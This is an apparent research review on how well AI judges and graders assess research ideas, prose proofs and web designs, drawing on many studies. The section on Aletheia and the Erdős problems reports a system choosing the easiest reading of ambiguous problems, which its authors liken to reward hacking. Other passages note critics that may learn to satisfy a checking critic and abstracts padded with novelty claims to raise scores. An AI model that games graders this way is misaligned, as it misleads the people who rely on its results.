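The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), collected ideas from 49 researchers and an AI agent. Another group of 79 researchers, which included some of the contributors, reviewed the ideas without knowing whether a person or the agent had written each one. On average, they rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

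For the second, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the agent's ideas and 19 of the experts'. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the method being tested. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

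| Average score, 1–10 | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the model's ideas and 0.05 for the experts'. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. The experts' ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but no difference was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Three become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study shows that the model's early advantage disappeared, but doesn't establish whether its ideas were worse.

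Differences in effort probably don't explain the drop. The people working on the model's ideas spent less time on them (an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 for the other group) but knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave the two groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

A search also has to pick the better ideas within each group, but there was little sign that higher-rated ideas turned out better. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts'. For effectiveness scores, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.02, respectively. But the samples are small, and with 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the measured correlations towards zero. The early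 ratings may therefore have had some predictive value that the study was too small to detect.

### What the early reviewers missed

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated the paper they expected to result. One reviewer found an idea's results hard to predict but thought it would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded. Afterwards, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been tested against a strong alternative.

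The model also proposed experiments that were unrealistic within three months. One proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a system's answers, and an early reviewer singled this out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language-model judge instead, which a later reviewer criticised. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way from six of the model's 24 ideas and from none of the experts' ideas. Leaving out those six didn't change the study's conclusions.

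The early reviewers were experts, so the result casts doubt on using humans to score research ideas, as well as on using models. A judge that reproduced these experts' ratings perfectly would have predicted the outcomes just as badly.

The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists the study among tests run only once, on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well produce better ideas, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. The reviewers' trouble predicting results is less likely to have gone away, because they had it with the experts' ideas too.

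### How closely do judges match experts?

Most other studies evaluate only the proposal, testing whether judges agree with experts about it. In the largest set of comparisons, from *Ideation Arena* (August 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 choices between pairs of proposals. Each of 24 AI systems received the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a real paper and proposed a new method. The scientists chose the proposal they would rather invest time and resources in, without knowing which systems had written the two.

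Fourteen models then judged the same pairs. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 72.6% on overall quality, compared with 50.6% for random guessing. The models did worst on feasibility, where the best judge scored 64.6% and only three exceeded 60%.

Experts find feasibility hard to judge too. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), six experts rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations. The reliability of their average rating was 0.82 for originality but 0.45 for feasibility. This implies a reliability of about 0.12 for a single expert's feasibility ratings, so a judge could disagree with an expert about feasibility and still be right.

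*Ideation Arena* also allows an indirect check of expert ratings against outcomes. Each task came from a published paper with at least ten citations, so the paper's own idea had presumably worked. Experts did not give higher ratings to systems whose proposals were closer to that idea (the rank correlation was −0.04). However, the similarity measure may have been too crude to detect a connection, because it placed proposals almost as close to each other as to the paper's idea.

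### Why 72.6% and 56.8% aren't comparable

In *Ideation Arena*, experts agreed with one another on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. The best judge scored 72.6%, but this doesn't show that it is more reliable than an expert, because the study defines the two measures separately and the experts' figure covers just the 3,888 pairs that at least two experts reviewed.

The experts' figure of 56.8% is hard to interpret even by itself. The study reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the same experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two options are chosen equally often, an alpha of 0.61 would normally mean about 80% agreement. Ties make up only 11% of the verdicts in the full dataset, so they can't explain the whole gap between 80% and 56.8%.

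Using the same pairs and the same scoring rule wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of experts prefer one particular idea. Two randomly chosen experts then agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

A judge that always picks the more popular idea agrees with a randomly chosen expert 70% of the time. It has learned what experts usually prefer, but their preferences may be only weakly related to whether an idea would work.

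*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found almost this pattern when it compared finished research reports. On the same ten pairs, two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The judge matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

Correlations with an average rating have a similar problem. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts rated 50 proposals, and their ratings correlated at 0.56. The three best judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which is less noisy than either expert's ratings. Against a single expert, they would correlate at about 0.45 to 0.52, slightly below the agreement between the two experts.

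The first Stanford study raises the further objection that a judge can be more consistent than people because it relies on features that merely tend to accompany good ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* tested automated reviewers on the ideas that people had rated in the top and bottom quarters. One of them, from a system called the AI Scientist, agreed with the human reviewers only 43.3% of the time. The ideas that the agent ranked highest among its own also differed greatly from those a human expert chose, and the expert's choices tended to score higher with the human reviewers.

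### Learning from 6,749 scientists

Bao and colleagues invited scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 models had written about the question in the scientist's own preprint. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and reported how willing they would be to adopt them.

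No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The best judge could search the literature. Telling a judge about the scientist's own ideas helped in most settings, but it did not significantly help the best judge.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' preferences. They turned each scientist's ratings into pairs of hypotheses and trained the model to score the preferred one higher, by a wider margin where the ratings were further apart. On new pairs in biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The strongest existing reward model did so 49%, 53% and 55% of the time. Bao and colleagues report an improvement over leading models of up to 27%, or 14 percentage points on average.

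This is good evidence that a model can learn scientists' taste from enough examples, but that taste is biased. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and rated them as more probable and feasible, though less novel. A search guided by the trained model could drift towards what each scientist already thinks. The tests used a fixed set of hypotheses, so they don't show whether the model would stay accurate under selection pressure. They also don't show whether the hypotheses it rates highly are true.

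### Comparing ideas with a hidden solution

Judges do much better when they have an answer to compare with. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 recent machine-learning papers into a version of Twenty Questions. One model receives the problem a paper addresses and tries to discover the paper's solution by asking up to 100 yes-or-no questions. Another model answers them from the full paper. Every ten questions, the first model writes its best guess, and three judges who have the real solution rate how much of it the guess contains.

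People compared 498 pairs of guesses against the same solutions. In 91.2% of pairs, the judges agreed with the human majority on which guess was closer, or that the two were tied.

A judge choosing between two untested proposals has to estimate which would work, but a judge given the solution only has to recognise similar ideas in different words. People also find this easier, with a kappa of 0.83. The 91.2% therefore shows that judges can understand research ideas well enough to compare them, but not that they can predict which will succeed. Scoring against a reference answer also penalises a guess that solves the problem in a different and better way, so it can't guide a search for something new.

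Gao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by the ideas they can produce than by their judgment. In one experiment, four models each proposed a question in every round and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the guesses scored between 5.19 and 5.34 out of 10 whichever model chose. The weaker models gained more than a point over playing alone, so they could evidently recognise useful questions they hadn't thought of. But every question received an answer based on the real paper, which helped the models recover from poor choices, and a search for untested ideas has no such source of answers.

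### Careful work with few new ideas

Agents that carry out whole projects seem to be better at checking than at novelty. *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents that 35 laboratories ran for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with matched human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. They also scored higher overall, but that advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results.

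The gap was much larger in what the papers contributed. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, training a model on new material without it losing what it learned before. Of 166 human papers on the subject at leading conferences, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the conferences had already selected the human papers and the agents received equal credit for negative results.

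*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a much smaller check, in which human experts reviewed two papers written by agents and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers found no novel contribution and thought the experiments were poorly motivated.

The agents' reviews in the larger project were most useful when someone tested them. Agents that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An editor then turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Tests of major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and tests of minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A search could likewise ask judges to propose tests for code to run, instead of giving marks.

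Novelty is harder to test with a script, and a judge may be influenced by authors' claims of it. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles submitted to Britain's national research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with phrases claiming novelty, and in 30 of 34 subject areas the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. The phrases didn't necessarily cause the higher scores, because the articles may have been more original. But a search could add such phrases to any abstract, and would keep them if the score rose.

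### A narrower range of ideas

The ideas a search chooses from may also be too similar. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined 11,683 published papers. For each one, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight related earlier works and asked them to propose a new idea. Another model classified the results.

Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the ideas in the published papers. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of the human ones. Prompting the models to look for gaps across the papers may have encouraged this, but the pattern appeared in every model family tested.

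Bao and colleagues found that models without reasoning produced very similar hypotheses, while reasoning models covered a wider range. But every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect, a kind of hypothesis that can save other researchers from pursuing a false lead.

Scoring ideas one at a time doesn't reveal this narrowing, because each idea may be reasonable on its own. Selection can also make the narrowing worse. According to Maier, when the agents in the 936-agent project could see one another's scores, they crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. One remedy would be to keep separate populations for different kinds of idea, much like FunSearch's islands, and compare ideas only within each population.

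### Predicting results before running the experiment

Si and colleagues suggest training models on papers with known results to predict how well an idea will work, and cite 2025 work by Wen and colleagues on predicting the outcomes of AI research. A search could use such a model to choose which ideas to test by experiment. But published papers mostly describe methods that worked, so they contain few examples of the failures a search most needs to avoid.

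A predictor also has to be tested against results rather than opinions. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used a model that predicts how many citations a piece of research will receive. The model's choices matched human annotators' choices in 46 of 60 comparisons, but both could have been wrong about the citations.

Even a weak predictor would have some value. In the Stanford study, the correlation between scores and results was 0.17 for effectiveness among the model's ideas. Under the normal model of best-of-N, using a predictor with that correlation to choose the best of ten ideas would raise quality by 0.26 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.54 for a perfect predictor.

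### A trial of tournament rank

Whether a high rank in a tournament predicts success is still unknown. Co-Scientist's laboratory studies didn't include a sample of low-ranked hypotheses, and *Ideation Arena*'s ratings come from opinions about proposals. A trial based on the Stanford design could answer the question:

1. Run a tournament on several hundred ideas for the same kind of problem, then freeze the ranking.
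2. Draw ideas at random from the top fifth and the bottom fifth.
3. Assign them at random to researchers who don't know the ranks. If an idea proves impossible to carry out, count it as a failure instead of replacing it.
4. Have two researchers carry out each idea independently, to show how much the result depends on the person doing the work.
5. Measure the improvement over a baseline chosen in advance, and have reviewers score the finished work without knowing the ranks.

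If tournament ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with the results, the top fifth of ideas would do about 0.84 standard deviations better than the bottom fifth. A trial with about 24 ideas from each group, close to the size of the Stanford study, would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a correlation of 0.17, the trial would need about 70 ideas from each group. Experts and a judge could also rate the same ideas beforehand, so one set of experiments would test three of the four views.

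Success in this trial would show that a tournament can weed out poor ideas. Showing that the best-ranked ideas are better than those just below them would take far more work. With a correlation of 0.3, the top 5% would beat the rest of the top fifth by only about 0.27 standard deviations, so the trial would need about 220 ideas from each group. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out each one once would take about 45,000 hours. Automated execution could make this practical for research that runs entirely on computers.

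## Proofs in ordinary language: can a grader find the errors?

Unlike a research idea, a proof can be judged without an experiment, because a competent reader can in principle tell whether it is valid from the text and the works it cites. But proofs in ordinary language leave steps out. Mathematicians write "clearly" or "by standard arguments" and expect the reader to supply the rest, so a grader has to decide whether each missing step is routine, hard or false. A single false step can invalidate a long proof, even if the rest is well written.

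### A correct answer with a missing step

Suppose a sequence starts at $a_1 = \sqrt{2}$ and continues by the rule $a_{n+1} = \sqrt{2 + a_n}$. The problem asks what number the terms approach, with proof. A model answers:

> Call the limit $L$. Taking limits on both sides of the rule gives $L = \sqrt{2 + L}$, so $L^2 - L - 2 = 0$ and $(L-2)(L+1) = 0$. All the terms are positive, so $L = 2$.

The answer and the algebra are correct, but the proof never shows that the terms approach a limit. The same reasoning fails for 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each term is twice the previous one plus 1. It gives $L = 2L + 1$, so $L = -1$, although the terms grow without bound.

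A final-answer check would compare 2 with the answer key and pass the proof. A rubric might have four items, for setting up the equation, solving it, rejecting the negative root and stating the answer, and the proof would get full marks. If the rubric's writer had thought to add a fifth item, "shows that the limit exists", the proof would still score 0.8, which might be enough to make it a parent in a search.

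A line-by-line grader has the best chance of finding the error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to read from the beginning and stop at the first error or unjustified leap, which here is "Call the limit $L$". Even this grader could miss the gap, because the line seems only to introduce notation, when it also assumes that the limit exists.

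The repair is short. If a term is below 2, the next is below $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Also, $a_{n+1}^2 - a_n^2 = (2 - a_n)(1 + a_n)$, which is positive, so the terms keep rising. A sequence that rises but stays below 2 has a limit. Some experts would consider this too routine to write out, so two careful graders could give the original proof different marks.

### Writing, criticising and repairing proofs

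Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a search that keeps a population of prose proofs, much as FunSearch keeps a population of programs. One model writes, criticises and repairs them:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 separate critiques of each. A critique lists the faults it finds and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
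2. The system averages the scores and selects the 64 best proofs.
3. It pairs each of them with eight of its critiques, preferring those that found a fault.
4. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, which adds 512 proofs to the pool.
5. The loop repeats for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 critiques.

The critic's training began with proofs that experts had scored, and it earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But the critic could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the fault, and the repair step would then try to fix something that wasn't wrong. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' marks for critiques to train a second critic to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as marked by the second critic, from 0.85 to 0.96. Part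 of the rise may therefore come from the first critic learning to write critiques that the second marks highly.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts' scores. A proof was labeled correct if none of the faults reported in repeated critiques were confirmed. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts, but a proof whose flaws every critique missed would have entered the training data as correct.

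The strongest evidence for the system comes from experts who marked its best proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. These results are much better than those of Wang's experiments on school mathematics, where training against small judges either produced no gain or collapsed. Some of the other reported gains, including those from repeated repair on problems shortlisted for the IMO, are based only on the judgments of the system's own critic.

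*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) got a similar result without training anything. Its critic writes a "bug report" that separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete. The missing limit above is a justification gap. The critic skips every step that depends on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes that step's conclusion and keeps checking, so the next repair can deal with several problems at once. A second review can delete false complaints from the report before the model revises the proof.

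The pipeline solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models. MathArena, which evaluates models on new contests, had tested the same models by letting each pick the best of its 32 solutions to each problem. They scored between 21% and 38%, so repair achieved much more than selection did. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

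Huang and Yang report that their critic seldom misses critical errors, but they didn't measure its accuracy. They accept a proof only if it passes five checks. If the critic missed a flaw at random half the time, the flaw would survive all five checks only 3% of the time. But if the critic missed the flaw because the model gets a theorem wrong, all five checks would probably miss it.

### From contests to open problems

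Contest problems have short solutions that use standard theorems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tried a similar loop on research problems in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. Their system, Aletheia, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Google's Gemini. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a proof that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser, while a critical flaw sends the problem back to the generator for a new attempt. The verifier checks the finished proof without access to the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that this helped the model detect flaws it had overlooked, perhaps because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported.

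In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians could reach a clear verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but not an answer to the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Valid answer to the intended question | 13 |

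More than two thirds of the accepted proofs were wrong. The verifier still saved the mathematicians a lot of reading, but nobody knows how many correct proofs it rejected. The second row shows a different failure, where Aletheia interpreted an ambiguous problem in whichever way made it easiest. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking. A grader that interprets the problem the same way can check every step correctly and still accept the answer.

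Aletheia did much better in February 2026, using a newer version of Gemini, on ten research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on results they have proved but not published. It gave two answers to each of six problems, one per run, and declined the other four problems. Most of the experts consulted judged the better answer to each of the six problems correct. But three of the 12 answers were wrong, and Aletheia's verifier had passed all 12, so experts had to determine which run was better.

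### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader can accept a flawed proof or reject a valid one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), GPT-5's verdicts were right for 89.3% of 292 model-written proofs, close to the 90.4% that human graders achieved on a different set. But only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored 64%. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports from the same corpus that a right final answer is a poor guide to whether the proof is valid, and that models are worse at finding errors in their own proofs than in other models'.

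Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested three inexpensive models on IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 proofs with human marks. The models also received a correct reference solution. A proof counted as valid if people had given it at least 6 points out of 7, as they had for 34% of the proofs. Grayzel's figures imply these error rates:

| Grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
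|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| Majority of the three | 16% | 9% |
| All three must accept | 7% | 22% |

On a sample of 200 proofs, the two better models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a small fraction of the cost. Requiring all three to accept a proof is the safest rule for certifying a result, but about one in seven of the proofs that passed this test was still flawed.

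That share depends heavily on how many of the candidates are correct. Suppose only one proof in 20 is correct, as might happen with open problems, and the strictest rule keeps the same error rates. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept 39 of the 50 correct ones and 65 of the 950 flawed ones, so more than 60% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. Aletheia's results on the Erdős problems could therefore have come from a fairly good verifier working on problems that were mostly too hard for the generator.

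A search for a new proof also has no reference solution to give the grader. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six American Olympiad problems, making 48 test proofs worth between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement with expert marks on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models' ordinary grading stayed below 0.70, and without them no model exceeded 0.53. The best remedy they found has a model argue for each possible mark and then compares the arguments, but it also needs the reference solution.

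*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which rejecting a flawed proof counts only if the grader also gives a sound reason. GPT-OSS-120B accepted over 95% of valid proofs but caught only 32% of flawed ones. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, caught 56%. When the test counted only the verdict, the models' average on flawed proofs was 12 points higher, so they had often rejected flawed proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons.

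Graders are particularly weak at judging nearly correct proofs. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an existing grader marked 98 almost-correct proofs as fully correct. A grader improved by automatic search made this mistake 70 times, but it also rejected more of the correct proofs. Averages over many proofs can hide such mistakes. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-GradingBench, an automatic grader's scores for 170 systems correlated at 0.87 with experts' scores, yet the paper recommends the grader only as an aid to human marking.

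The most favourable result on research problems comes from *QED* (2026), an open-source system that uses separate agents to write and check proofs and makes the prover label the key original step. Its checker accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts then accepted all 17. Because the sample is so small, up to about 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be flawed. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

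Graders also reject correct proofs, for different reasons than they accept wrong ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model marked three proofs as wrong for leaving out a case that a longer human proof had covered. Experts overruled it because the statement didn't require that case. Human graders make such mistakes too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians marked the same answers to research-level problems on a scale of 0 to 3, and two graders gave the same mark 56% of the time. Sometimes the second grader rejected an answer because they didn't know that a result it cited was real.

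### What referees found in research proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and had about 30 experts referee the 39 resulting proofs. At least one system solved seven of the problems, sometimes by a new route. The referees repeatedly complained that the proofs covered routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed through the hardest steps. Some proofs appealed to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

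This pattern is awkward for a line-by-line grader. Most of the lines are correct, because most of the detail is in the easy parts of the proof, and the error may lie in one short sentence. The grader also has to check that each cited source exists and contains the result attributed to it. In one of Feng's examples, Aletheia cited a real 1976 paper for a "classical result" that isn't in it, and a grader would have to read the paper to find out.

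A company's own experts can also be too optimistic. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company first thought its proof of one problem from the February round was likely correct, then concluded after outside analysis that the proof was wrong.

Referees' reports are useful for testing graders, but there are few of them. To build such a test, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one system's error-filled proofs from the second round and kept the remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of about 30 proofs. Three of the 16 were correct, which is far too few to measure how often a grader rejects correct proofs.

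By the third round, in October 2026, the best systems had improved a lot. First Proof (2026) reports that a system called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and that GPT-6 Astra, the model it runs on, solved seven by itself. The organisers now deduct marks for wrong proofs to discourage low-confidence submissions. Citations and writing were weaker than correctness. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

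### Formalisation brings back a verifier

A mathematician who doesn't want to rely on any grader can have the proof formalised. In Lean, the claim becomes a precise statement built from explicit definitions. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. In the earlier example, a Lean proof would have to show that a limit exists before using it, because the assumptions don't provide one.

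Formalisation now works for some of the hardest results in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The community certified it the next day after several independent checks, sooner than any team of referees could have read it.

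Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows that a formal check can find errors that human referees miss. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, had a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts had relied on those arguments for years, so long acceptance doesn't guarantee that a proof has been completely checked.

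Lean coverage is still uneven. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. In October it released 372 more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these had a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

### Combining a prose search with a formal check

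Prose is quicker to write and easier to revise, while Lean is better at certifying the result. A combined search can use both:

1. Mathematicians write the formal statement and check it before the search begins.
2. A model searches for a proof in prose, with a judge choosing which attempts to develop.
3. A second agent divides the most promising proof into small claims and translates them into Lean, which accepts each one or reports where it fails.
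4. If a claim fails, the agent tries to fill the gap. If it can't, the claim goes back to the prose search as a new problem.
5. The search ends when Lean has accepted every claim and the final statement.

Here the judge's mistakes waste time but can't certify a false result. The list of accepted claims also gives the search a measure of progress. But a failed translation doesn't prove there is an error, because the agent may be unable to formalise a correct step.

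Several projects have used parts of this design. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote a prose proof about the physics of charged particles. Claude Code then used it as the plan for 10,000 lines of Lean, supervised by a mathematician. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) paired an agent that works in prose with one that formalises proofs. The formalising agent filled significant gaps in both the prose proof and the papers it relied on. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus keeps the formal check throughout. It resolved open problems with a computer-checked proof of each, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

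### What Lean doesn't check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A small slip in the formal statement can change its meaning. In Lean, for example, 2 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, so choosing the wrong number type can make a hard claim trivial. If someone had formalised the Erdős problems as Aletheia interpreted them, its 50 misdirected answers could all have passed.

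Such defects are common enough to matter. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) ran automatic checks on sets of labelled formal statements. In one set, a numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and experts found real defects in all 41. A language model that compared the meaning of the formal and informal versions had missed many of the defects found this way. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 results, when Leech and colleagues wrote about them, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

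Checking a statement is usually far less work than checking a proof, but the amount varies. The Riemann hypothesis is one sentence about where a particular function equals zero, while a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any definition could change the theorem. One participant in a February discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) had pushed for automatic formalisation on a project but was turned down because checking the statements would take too much effort.

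A proof can be verified automatically once someone has formalised it and checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Such proofs now include some of the longest and hardest in mathematics. A proof that exists only in prose still depends on graders or referees, as did more than half of OpenAI's October results. Even in a combined search, a judge usually chooses which unfinished ideas to pursue.

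Formalisation helps less with the other things mathematicians want from a proof. Feng and colleagues point out that it can't guarantee proper credit to earlier work, and Abouzaid and colleagues know of no concrete way to measure whether an AI system's conjectures and definitions are interesting or useful. There is no automatic verifier for clarity either. A 76,000-line version of the Riemann hypothesis proof appeared five days after the 17-million-line one, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it also passed the computer checks. A program can count the lines and confirm that both versions are correct, but mathematicians have to judge whether either one helps them understand why the hypothesis is true.

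## Design quality: does a model's taste match people's?

When a search produces a web page, chart or image, software can check only some of the requirements. It can test whether a web page loads, whether its buttons work and whether its text has enough contrast to be legible. No test can settle whether the page looks good, because that depends on the people who look at it.

Combining functional tests and judgments of taste in one score is risky. Suppose a theatre wants a booking page, and its evaluator has ten yes-or-no items of equal weight. Software tests eight of them, and a judge decides the other two, which are whether the layout and the colours are attractive. An early page passes five tests and both design items, so it scores 0.7. A later page passes all eight tests but neither design item, so it scores 0.8. The later page ranks higher, and nobody watching only the total would notice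 that the design had got worse. This could easily happen, because a broken button is easier to fix than an ugly layout.

It is safer to keep the two scores separate, require the final page to pass every test, and choose the best-looking page that does. During the search, an attractive page with one broken button should stay available as a parent.

People also agree more when they check a design against specific questions than when they judge it by taste. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had experts compare pairs of web pages that models had built for the same request. Two experts gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs without guidance, and on 92% when they had a list of yes-or-no questions about the request, the page's static quality and its behaviour. The questions probably helped partly by getting experts to judge which page did more of what the user asked, rather than which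 was better overall. The resulting labels are therefore better evidence about function than about taste.

### How closely do judges match people?

Li and colleagues used such labels to test judges on 654 pairs. The best judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. Judges did over 8 points better on average when they compared two pages directly than when they scored each page separately. GPT-4.1 relied mostly on the code. Its agreement fell by 9.8 points when it saw only screenshots and by only 0.8 points when it saw just the code.

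*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judgments of appearance more directly. Professional designers rated 1,395 web pages on eight aspects, including colour, typography and layout. Ratings by seven leading models had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average. Under the normal model of best-of-N, selecting with a judge this accurate would achieve roughly half the possible gain. The share is probably lower for a search, because the rated pages were all different, and Landesberg found that judges are worse at choosing between answers to the same request.

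The researchers also damaged some of the pages on purpose, for example by spoiling the spacing or typography. Qwen3.8-Max gave 86% of the damaged pages the same overall score as the originals. When given both versions and asked to pick the damaged one, it was right about 80% of the time. A search that scores pages one at a time could therefore miss faults that the same model would detect in a direct comparison.

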